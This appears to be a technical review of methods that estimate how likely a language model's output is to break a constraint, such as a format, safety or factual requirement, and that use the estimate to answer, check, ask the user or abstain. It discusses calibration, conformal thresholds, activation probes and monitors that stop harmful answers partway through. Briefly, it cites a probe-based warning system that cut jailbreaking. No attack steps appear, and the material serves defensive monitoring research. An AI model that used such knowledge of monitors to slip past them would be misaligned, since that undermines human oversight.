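# Estimating the risk that a language model will break a constraint, and using the estimate to abstain, ask or check further

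## Violation probability, calibration and the choice to answer, check, ask or abstain

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers usually place requirements on the output, such as that it be valid JSON, contain no instructions for making a weapon, agree with a source document, or name only columns that exist in a database. A constraint is any requirement that a completed answer either meets or breaks, and the checker is the program, person or other model that decides which. Models sometimes break constraints. Researchers in selective prediction and uncertainty estimation try to estimate the probability of a break before a user sees the result, and to work out how a system should use the estimate.

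The system can release the answer, run extra verification, ask the user a question before going on (clarification), or return no answer or say that it has none to give (abstention). Extra verification is further computation or human review, used only on the risky cases. Choosing well among these options requires a probability that refers to the right event and some idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

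### The probability that an answer breaks the constraint

Since the software draws each token at random, one prompt can lead to many different answers. Multiplying the token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so a model with its sampling settings defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Some of them break the constraint. The sum of their probabilities is the violation probability of the prompt:

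R(x) = P(the answer breaks the constraint, given the prompt x)

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) defines the violation probability R(x) for a prompt x as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when an answer breaks the constraint and 0 when it does not. If several constraints apply, the indicator is 1 when the answer breaks any of them. R(x) depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model and the prompt, so changing the temperature (the setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely) can change R(x). The average of R(x) over all prompts is the base risk, which is the violation rate of a system that answers everything.

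*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also defines a violation probability for a prefix, the part of an answer already written, as the chance that the text continued from there ends up unsafe. The paper estimates it by sampling 16 continuations and taking the share that a judge model marks unsafe. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers to a prompt begin with "Sure", and 90 percent of those break a safety rule. The other 80 percent begin with "Sorry", and 2.5 percent of those break it. The prompt's violation probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20. After the first word, the probability becomes 0.90 if the word is "Sure" and 0.025 if it is "Sorry". The original 0.20 was correct as the weighted average of the two, and the probability changes because the first word adds information.

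A model's confidence that a particular answer is true differs from its violation probability, which is how often the answers it generates break the constraint. A common way to measure confidence is to show the model a question with a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If the constraint is factual correctness and a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all of a thousand samples, the violation probability is 1, but the model's confidence in "Sydney" might still be 0.7.

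Mohandas distinguishes calibration from risk control using a generator that breaks the constraint in 10 percent of its answers and assigns the same confidence to good and bad ones. Because the confidence never varies, a threshold accepts either every answer or none, and if it accepts them, users see violations 10 percent of the time. Mohandas concludes that even perfect calibration does not control risk. This is slightly too strong, because calibrated confidence would be 0.9 for every answer, so a threshold of 0.95 would block them all and release no violations. But the example has no way to tell good answers from bad, and calibration cannot provide one.

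The decision depends on p, the probability that whatever the system is about to release breaks the constraint, given everything it has measured so far. Before generation, p is an estimate of R(x), and once an answer is finished, p is the probability that this particular answer breaks the constraint.

### A rule from costs

*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) traces the option of refusing to answer to Chow's work on machines that read characters on scanned business documents. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rule for rejecting a case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a released violation has loss C and an abstention has loss A, an answer with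 violation probability p has expected loss pC, so the system should abstain when p is greater than A/C.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the same rule to grade language models. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns q − (1−q)t/(1−t) points on average, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

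A check adds a third choice. Suppose that a released violation costs 100, an abstention 5 and a check 1. The check catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly blocks 5 percent of good answers, and a blocked answer counts as an abstention. Then:

- Answering costs 100p.
- Abstaining costs 5.
- Checking costs 1 for the check itself. With probability p the answer is a violation, which slips through a tenth of the time (0.1 × 100) and otherwise ends as an abstention (0.9 × 5), for 14.5 in all. With probability 1 − p the answer is good, and the wrongful blocks cost 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The total is 1 + 14.5p + 0.25(1 − p), or 1.25 + 14.25p.

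| True risk p | Answer | Check | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.32 | 5 | answer |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.39 | 5 | answer |
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.96 | 5 | check |
| 20% | 20.00 | 4.10 | 5 | check |
| 40% | 40.00 | 6.95 | 5 | abstain |

Answering and checking have the same expected loss at p = 1.25/85.75, about 1.5 percent, and checking and abstaining have the same expected loss at p = 3.75/14.25, about 26 percent. Checking is the best choice between those two values. Without a check, the system would switch from answering to abstaining at 5 percent, so in most of this range the check replaces abstention. The range depends heavily on the quality of the check. If it caught only half of the violations, it would be worth running only between about 2.6 and 7.2 percent.

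Each option's expected loss is a straight line in p, and the thresholds are the values of p where the option with the lowest expected loss changes. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this analysis to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted the calendar. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked the user at intermediate ones and went ahead at high ones. Horvitz also pointed out that the thresholds should depend on the situation, since an unwanted calendar window does more harm to a user who is concentrating on other work.

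Zellinger and colleagues found the same kind of middle band useful in chains of language models, where a small model handles each query first. If its confidence is high, the system returns the answer. If its confidence is middling, the query goes to a larger, more expensive model, and if it is very low, the system abstains immediately. Their measure of total loss combined errors, computing costs and abstentions. Compared with letting only the last model abstain, early abstention lowered this loss by a modest 2.2 percent on average over six benchmarks. Computing costs fell by 13.0 percent and errors by 5.0 percent, while abstention rose by 4.1 percent. Average results on individual benchmarks ranged from 2 percent worse to 7.3 percent better.

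Evidence from small open models suggests that telling a model the penalty for a mistake and letting it decide whether to answer works poorly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, became as likely to abstain as to answer only when its confidence fell to 38.6 percent. If that confidence is calibrated, the scoring rule above implies a penalty of only about 0.63 points for a mistake. With a stated threshold, a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 percentage points in the threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B thresholds of 65 and 85 percent in the prompt for 2,000 trivia questions. It answered 79.4 percent of the time, got 42.9 percent of those answers wrong, and scored worse than if it had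 never answered.

### What a wrong estimate costs

A decision made outside the model is only as good as the risk estimate p. Suppose the system rates a case at 1 percent when the true risk is 5 percent. It answers, with a true expected loss of 5, when a check would have reduced that to 1.96, so the error adds 3.04. If the system instead rates a case at 5 percent when the true risk is 1 percent, it runs a check, with an expected loss of 1.39, when answering would have had an expected loss of 1.00, so the error adds 0.39. With these values, understating the risk does nearly eight times as much damage as overstating it.

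Many errors in the estimated risk don't change the decision. A case rated at 10 percent whose true risk is 20 percent is checked either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that a class has a probability above 0.8, whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96. A system therefore needs accurate estimates near its thresholds, but rough ones are enough elsewhere. When estimates near the threshold are wrong, Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this for estimated class probabilities that contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class to address the problem.

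### When to ask the user

When the risk comes from an unclear request, a question to the user can change which answer the model should write, while a check examines the answer it has already written. Suppose someone asks a database assistant for last quarter's sales, and the assistant cannot tell whether they mean the fiscal or the calendar quarter. The risk is 20 percent, and the best option so far is to run the check, with an expected loss of 4.10. If the user's reply would lower the risk to 1 percent, the system could then answer with an expected loss of 1.00, so the question is worth 3.10 before counting the interruption. The system should ask if interrupting the user adds a loss of 2, and run the check if it adds 4.

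Asking a question can be worthwhile even if the average risk stays the same after the reply. Suppose a violation counts as a loss of 100 and abstaining as a loss of 5. Four replies in five put the risk at 0.5 percent, and the fifth puts it at 98 percent. The average risk is still 20 percent, but the system can now answer in the first group and abstain in the second, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.40. A question has no value if every possible reply would lead to the same action at the same risk, however uncertain the model is.

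*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language-model agents. The model writes down a probability for each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely each reply is, revises its probabilities as if it had received that reply, and works out how well the best action would then do. The question's net value is the expected improvement minus a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question's net value is positive.

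The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animal guessing, worth 1 point, with diagnosis, worth 10, it scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, with 0.01 deducted for each question. A confidence threshold ignores the stakes, which probably explains much of that gap. The method's weak point is its probabilities. Both the beliefs about the user and the imagined replies come from prompting the model, so any miscalibration affects the computed value of a question. The benchmark tasks also had known payoffs, which someone has to set in other settings.

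### Measuring the answers and measuring the estimate

When a system can abstain, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the violation rate among those inputs. Neither means much alone, since a system can reach a selective risk of zero by answering almost nothing. In experiments by Terven and colleagues, one filter set to an 85 percent threshold released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions, and both were correct.

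An operator who cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error can instead seek the highest coverage at a given selective risk, or the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's formulation. The system answers below some level of risk, abstains above it and, where necessary, chooses at random for cases exactly at that level. They also showed that this strategy needs only the correct ordering of cases by risk, so the operator can tune the threshold on labelled data without knowing the probabilities.

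Ordering and calibration are separate properties that need separate measures. Estimates are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10 percent of the cases rated 10 percent turn out to be violations. Three measures are in common use.

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good answer, with ties counting half. It measures ordering only; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.
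- Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts cases into bins by stated probability, often ten of equal width. It takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed violation rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. It responds to both calibration and ordering, and lower is better.

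Two answers in a set of ten violate a constraint. One estimator gives each of the eight compliant answers a 65 percent probability of violation and each of the two violations 75 percent. Another gives each of the ten answers 20 percent.

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Average cost under the rule above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% for good, 75% for bad | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 5.00 (abstains on all) |
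| 20% for every case | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 4.10 (checks all) |

The first estimator separates the good cases from the bad ones perfectly, but all its ratings are above 26 percent, so the system abstains on all ten cases. The second estimator gives every case the same estimate, yet the system does better with it because that estimate is right on average. With the threshold raised to 70 percent and the check removed, the system using the first estimator answers the eight good cases and abstains on the two bad ones, for an average loss of 1.00 per case. A few labelled examples are enough to find this threshold.

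Recalibration does this systematically, by fitting a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. Terven and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's own true-or-false confidence by fitting two parameters on 500 labelled questions. The Brier score on trivia answers fell from 0.314 to 0.189. This improvement came entirely from calibration, since a curve that only rises keeps the scores in the same order, and the AUROC stayed at 0.779. Averaged over the two thresholds, coverage dropped from 71.0 to 20.2 percent and selective risk from 35.7 to 23.0 percent, and the overall score rose from below that of always abstaining to slightly above it. A separately trained selector that ordered answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852, improved both, reaching 30.9 percent coverage at 14.5 percent selective risk.

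The calibration did not carry over to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where the same recalibrated filter answered 10.7 percent of the questions and got 63.6 percent of those wrong. The trained selector had a lower error rate, 43.0 percent, but still scored below always abstaining. The precise error rates deserve little weight because the test covered one model and graded it by exact string matching, which rejects some correct answers, but these limitations less easily explain the drop from one dataset to the other.

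Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable. If the true probability of a violation is 20 percent, a forecast of 20 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.16 against yes-or-no outcomes, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues instead score their forecasts against the share of sampled continuations that break the rule. That share can be 0.2, so a perfect forecast can score zero. Their score of 0.0141 for Qwen3-8B on one safety dataset therefore can't be compared directly with a selector's 0.154 on trivia.

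### A threshold without a probability

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to choose a score threshold that bounds an error rate for new inputs, without turning the score into a probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version, split conformal prediction. The method takes any score that is higher for worse cases and computes it on n labelled cases that played no part in building the score. For an error level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.

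With 99 calibration scores and an error level of 10 percent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case then scores at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 90 percent. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives the counting argument for this. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the old and new scores combined, so the probability that it is among the lowest 90 is 90/100.

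The calculation also shows when there are too few examples. With eight scores and a 10 percent level, k is 9, but there is no ninth score. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives the standard convention for this case, which is to set the threshold to infinity. The guarantee then still holds but is useless. A finite threshold requires at least nine scores at a 10 percent level and at least 99 at a 1 percent level.

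The guarantee applies to the score, and *PASC* (2026), which covers systems that chain several language-model steps, states it that way. Its meaning for violations depends on which cases are in the calibration set. Suppose the 99 cases are all known violations and the score is the estimated risk with its sign reversed. The 90th smallest score then corresponds to the 10th smallest risk estimate, and a system that flags everything at or above that estimate will catch at least 90 percent of future violations on average. This does not guarantee that 90 percent of the released answers are good, because that share also depends on how common violations are. A guarantee on the answered cases requires a different procedure.

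The guarantee holds for any score, including random noise, but Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the result depends on the score. With a random score, a system would have to flag about 90 percent of all cases to catch 90 percent of violations. The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so the system can catch a much smaller share of violations on hard prompts than on easy ones and still average 90 percent overall.

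The conformal guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling the order of all the cases, old and new, would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that exchangeability is weaker than independence from a common source and is the property the method needs. In a deployed system, distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used for calibration and those met in use, can easily break exchangeability, and so can an updated model or a new sampling temperature. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a related conformal method, one that limits selective risk, on multiple-choice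 questions with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When they altered the mix of question groups even mildly, the standard threshold exceeded its risk budget in up to 47 percent of trials.

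## Predicting failures from a model's internal state before it writes

A risk estimate saves the most computation when it is made before the model writes anything. The only evidence then is the prompt and what the model has computed from it. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. The model produces its first word from the activations at the last token of the prompt. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, can sometimes predict a property of the whole answer.

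An early method of this kind used attention, the operation by which a layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints. If a user asks for a film by a certain director that won a certain award, the director and the award are each a constraint, and an answer that misses either is an error. The paper's SAT Probe uses how strongly the model attends to the words that name each constraint to predict whether the answer will meet it. In Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, weak attention to the constraint correlated with wrong answers. Over ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts, the probe predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence, and it could do so halfway through the layers. But someone has to mark which words state the constraint,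 which is easier for a director's name than for "answer in valid JSON".

### Training a probe on what the model did

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) dropped the marking and used the activations directly. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts and save the activations at the last prompt token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they took them from layer 18 of 32.
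2. Let the model finish each answer, and label what it did, for example whether it kept to the requested format.
3. Fit a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability for each behavior.
4. On held-out prompts, find the lowest confidence cut-off above which at least 90 percent of the probe's predictions are right.
5. For a new prompt, use the prediction if its confidence reaches the cut-off, and otherwise let the model write as usual. If no cut-off passed step 4, make no predictions at all.

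A program can label the examples from the finished text, so nobody has to grade answers by hand. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train the probe. Ashok and May define the probe's consistency as the share of its predictions that match the model's later behavior.

Ashok and May's largest experiment used the probe to save computation. On 27 text classification datasets, the model normally wrote an explanation before giving its answer. When the probe confidently predicted that answer, the system returned the prediction and skipped the explanation. This cut computation by 65 percent on average. Accuracy fell by 1.34 percentage points in the worst case and rose slightly on average, because the model would often have got the prompts wrong anyway when the probe misjudged its answer. In a separate test on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they trained and calibrated the probes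 on datasets other than the one they tested. This cut computation by 81 percent and lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points.

The same method can predict whether a model will abstain. KnownUnknown and SelfAware both mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and the probe made predictions on over 15 percent of prompts in the first and 44 percent in the second. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests, it made predictions on 83 percent. Consistency was above 90 percent on all three. Whether a request is malicious is largely visible in the prompt, which probably explains the high coverage on WildJailbreak.

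Format errors were harder to predict. Ashok and May took questions from three question-answering datasets and asked for the answer either as exactly three bullet points or as JSON with set fields. The probes did better on the bullet points. On JSON, they made predictions for just over 8 percent of prompts in two datasets, with a consistency of at least 84 percent, and for none in the third. When they made no prediction, the system had to let the model write.

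Consistency also counts correct predictions that the format will be valid. If 84 percent of the answers above the cut-off were valid JSON, a probe that always predicted success would score 84 percent without catching any failures. There is also some doubt about the label, because the appendix defines the JSON format with two fields, a short answer and a list of entities, while the sample prompt also asks for a list of references. An answer without references could count as a success or a failure, depending on the definition used.

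The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking (using a prompt to get the model to break its safety rules) by 91 percent. That figure is hard to judge because the abstract does not give the share of harmless requests that the system blocked.

### What the 90 percent promises

Both versions claim a provable guarantee on the probe's errors, and the preprint quotes the standard conformal result in support. But step 4 uses a different rule to set the cut-off.

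Standard conformal calibration gives each new prompt a set of possible behaviors. At an error level of 10 percent, it guarantees that, on average, at least 90 percent of these sets contain the true behavior. If there are only two possible behaviors, a set containing both is always correct but useless as a prediction. Suppose that 80 prompts out of 100 get both behaviors and the other 20 get only one, which is wrong half the time. The guarantee holds because 90 of the 100 sets contain the true behavior, even though the only usable predictions are no better than chance.

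The rule in step 4 requires the probe to be right on 90 percent of the prompts above the cut-off. Operators care about this accuracy, but the rule establishes it only for the validation data and makes no allowance for luck. Suppose 20 validation prompts lie above a cut-off and the probe is right on 18. A probe with a true accuracy of 80 percent on such prompts would do at least this well 21 percent of the time. The search also tries many cut-offs and keeps the lowest one that passes, which makes a lucky pass more likely.

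Accuracy on new prompts from the same source should be close to 90 percent if thousands of validation prompts were above the cut-off, though it can still fall a little short, and it can be well below 90 percent if only a few were. On the JSON task, where few prompts cleared the cut-off, consistency was 84 percent, below the 90 percent target. To guarantee 90 percent accuracy among the predicted cases, the rule would have to require more than 90 percent on the validation set, with a larger margin for smaller sets.

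### Wrong answers and long answers

Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but these performed near chance. They argue that this is because a linear probe can find only what the activations already encode, so it cannot predict an error when the model does not contain the information needed to recognize it.

Later results suggest that this limit depends on the task. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained similar probes to predict success in mathematics and programming. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words of the question. On programming, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, but the words alone gave 0.86, so much of the signal was available without looking inside the model.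 A model may well encode that a problem is hard without encoding the solution, but it can be wrong about a fact without encoding any sign of difficulty.

Probe performance also seems to depend on whether the model has been instruction-tuned. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that probes applied before generation reach AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 on instruction-tuned models, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on Llama base models, which have not had that training. Ashok and May's main model appears to be a base model, which may partly explain their near-chance result.

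They also found lower consistency on prompts that led to longer outputs, but the correlation was only about −0.06. Lugoloobi and colleagues have stronger evidence that long reasoning makes prediction harder. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network using the same activations still reached 0.76, so the activations may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe misses. But the network did much worse than the linear probe on a related task, predicting how often the model would solve each problem.

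A probe is less useful once an answer exists. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a model's output confidence detected errors as well as or better than probes at every size above 410 million parameters. A probe's advantage is that it can run before the first token, for example to trigger a document search or block an answer. Probes that run during generation can detect a failure only after it has started. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), probes on a Mistral model flagged 99 percent of the responses that fell into repetitive loops, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun.

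Probes also need activations, which companies do not give to users of closed models. *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* examines a workaround in which a probe on a small open model predicts whether a stronger closed model will answer correctly. Such a probe can use only the question, not the stronger model's computation.

### Whether the model will follow an instruction

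Probes can also detect in advance whether a model will follow an instruction, but the signals they use seem specific to the type of instruction. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations from before generation. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but were near chance on new types of instruction. A probe trained on word limits may therefore fail to predict whether a model will use a banned word, and an operator would need labelled failures for each type of constraint. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo et al. (2025) found that internal states gave better uncertainty estimates than existing methods but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

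One possible remedy is to predict from internal variables that play a causal role in the model's behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) identified such variables and found that, on unfamiliar inputs, they gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with simpler signals, using format instructions that a program can check. The test set contained 600 prompts that the model had followed and 600 that it had not.

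| Signal before generation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence, 0 to 9 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How predictable the prompt's text is to the model | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Linear probe on the last prompt token | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, so the first two signals are close to guessing. The probe's results are probably slightly too high, because Dong and colleagues report results from the layer that performed best on the validation prompts. They conclude that the probes are still far from reliable.

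A rough calculation shows how useful a probe with an AUROC of 0.76 is. Suppose that 5 percent of prompts lead to a violation, and that the probe's scores for failures and successes form two bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5 percent of the successes then catches about a quarter of the failures. The risk is about 21 percent among flagged prompts and 4 percent among the rest. With the costs used earlier, checking is the best choice when the risk is between about 1.5 and 26 percent, so the system would check every prompt, flagged or not. With well-calibrated scores and better cut-offs, the system could release the answers to about a fifth of the prompts unchecked, but it would still check nearly all the others.

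Refusals are much easier to predict, even by just asking the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil had four large models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Their predictions separated refusals from compliance well. Sensitivity (d′, the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves assumed for the two outcomes) was 2.4 to 3.5, which corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.96 to 0.99. It dropped substantially on borderline requests, where a forecast would be most useful.

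### Several constraints in one answer

Models can fail often even when given a single constraint. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) describes a test in which models were allowed to suggest only peer-reviewed journal articles. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke the constraint in 74.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0 percent, often by naming well-known conference papers. With reasoning, the rates were 13.2 and 26.0 percent.

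The risk compounds when a prompt contains several constraints. If a model meets each of ten constraints 95 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If failures on ten constraints were independent, a model would have to meet each constraint about 99.5 percent of the time to meet all ten 95 percent of the time. A model that meets each constraint 95 percent of the time would meet all ten 95 percent of the time if its failures always fell on the same answers, but only 50 percent of the time if no two fell on the same answer. An operator with a calibrated risk estimate for each constraint can add the estimates to get an upper limit on the risk of breaking at least one, however the failures overlap.

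Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Programs checked every answer. With one constraint, models met it about 72 percent of the time on average, and the rate for each constraint fell by roughly 8 percent of its value with each one added. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41 percent of the time and all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, first failed to meet all its constraints in more than half of its answers when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models reached that point at three or fewer. Vasileva designed the benchmark as a stress test, so these are not typical failure rates in everyday use.

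Within each model, failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. But multiplying success rates averaged over all models underestimates how often every constraint is met. With an average success rate of 41 percent per constraint, all eight constraints would be met less than 0.1 percent of the time, far below the observed 5.7 percent. One reason is that the 41 percent averages over weak and strong models, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes. An operator should therefore multiply rates measured on the model and type of prompt in question, rather than general averages.

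A model that fails on one version of a request is also more likely to fail on others. Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts by rephrasing them, changing a detail or adding a harmless extra instruction. GPT-5 followed 95.9 percent of the original prompts. For 78.4 percent of the prompts, it followed the original and all nine variants. If it had failed independently at the same rate on every version, the figure would have been about 66 percent.

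Extra computation helped only somewhat in Vasileva's tests. Planning before writing did not change the number of constraints a model could handle, but self-correction or allowing five attempts raised it by one or two.

### Restating a constraint and keeping it

Asking a model what its constraints are would be simpler than using a probe, but it would miss some failures because a model can break a constraint that it restates correctly. It could catch failures in which the model has lost track of a constraint, and some failures do look like this. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later the model recommended headphones for $349.

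*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026; earlier titled *Models Recall What They Violate*) tested this with 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Seven models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns as the user pressed for changes, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, a separate copy of the conversation asked the model to restate the constraints. Every restatement that was not cut off by a length limit passed the 80 percent accuracy mark. Passing was easy because the brief was still in the conversation and the model only had to copy it. Since practically every run passed, the test could not be used to separate the proposals that kept the constraints from those that broke them.

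Kruthof's main measure is the share of runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but its final proposal failed to respect at least one. This share ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and from 42.1 to 98.7 percent when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The share depends heavily on the judge because most of the failing proposals stretched a constraint without clearly violating it, including 91.1 percent of the failing runs under the Opus judge.

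Human raters give a better idea of how often the models broke a constraint outright. They found a violation in 7.7 percent of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure. Kruthof also had the models go over the brief again after the second and fourth turns, which lowered the failure rate for some models but not others.

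## Estimating risk partway through an answer by sampling its possible endings

Once a model has begun to answer, its words so far are further evidence of how the answer will end. A system can use this evidence by having the model finish the partial answer many times and counting the endings that break the constraint. Doing this at every token would be far too slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods. Early methods steered a model towards words that would let it meet a constraint, and many recent ones stop answers that are likely to become harmful.

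### Looking ahead to choose the next word

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A*esque Decoding*, described a procedure that looks a few tokens ahead before choosing each one. Suppose a sentence has to include the word "snow". The model may give "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word, but "snow" is more likely to follow "winter", so the procedure can prefer "winter". Each candidate's score is roughly

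log P(text so far) + λ × log P(constraint met within the next few tokens)

where λ sets how much the future counts. To estimate the second term, the procedure extends each candidate by a few tokens and takes the highest probability that the model gives the required word at any position in the extension. The authors tested it with an off-the-shelf GPT-2 on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing several given words. Compared with an earlier version that did not look ahead, the share of required words used rose only from 96.7 to 97.1 percent, but human ratings of the sentences rose from 2.50 to 2.70.

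This procedure searches for the most promising ending, which is enough for steering because it can keep choosing tokens that lead there. A monitor needs the share of endings that break the constraint, because the model samples its ending at random and may usually break the constraint even when the prefix has one very good ending.

Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. If the procedure compares k candidates and extends each by d tokens, the model generates k × d extra tokens for every token it keeps. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that lookahead took 8.62 to 15.35 times as much computation as greedy decoding, which simply takes the most probable token each time. They also tested a version in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. It ran 2.2 to 12.15 times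 faster than full lookahead.

For constraints that a formal grammar can express, software can guarantee a valid answer by ruling out any token that leaves no valid way to finish. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) points out that such a filter allows a token if even one valid completion exists, however low a probability the model assigns it.

### Adding up the endings in a simpler model

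The quantity a monitor needs is a sum over all possible endings:

P(violation | prefix) = Σ P(ending | prefix) × P(violation | prefix and ending)

The number of endings grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute this sum for a large language model. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, computed it for a much simpler model that they had trained to imitate the large one. Their substitute was a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of hidden states and draws each word from probabilities attached to the current state. What it writes next depends only on that state, z, so for a constraint on the text still to come the sum becomes

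P(violation | prefix) = Σ P(z | prefix) × P(violation | z)

with one term for each state. The program works out the second factor once, going backwards from the end of the text, and reuses it for every prefix. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as usual. The calculation also has no sampling noise, which Weng and colleagues describe as a serious problem for estimates of rare attributes.

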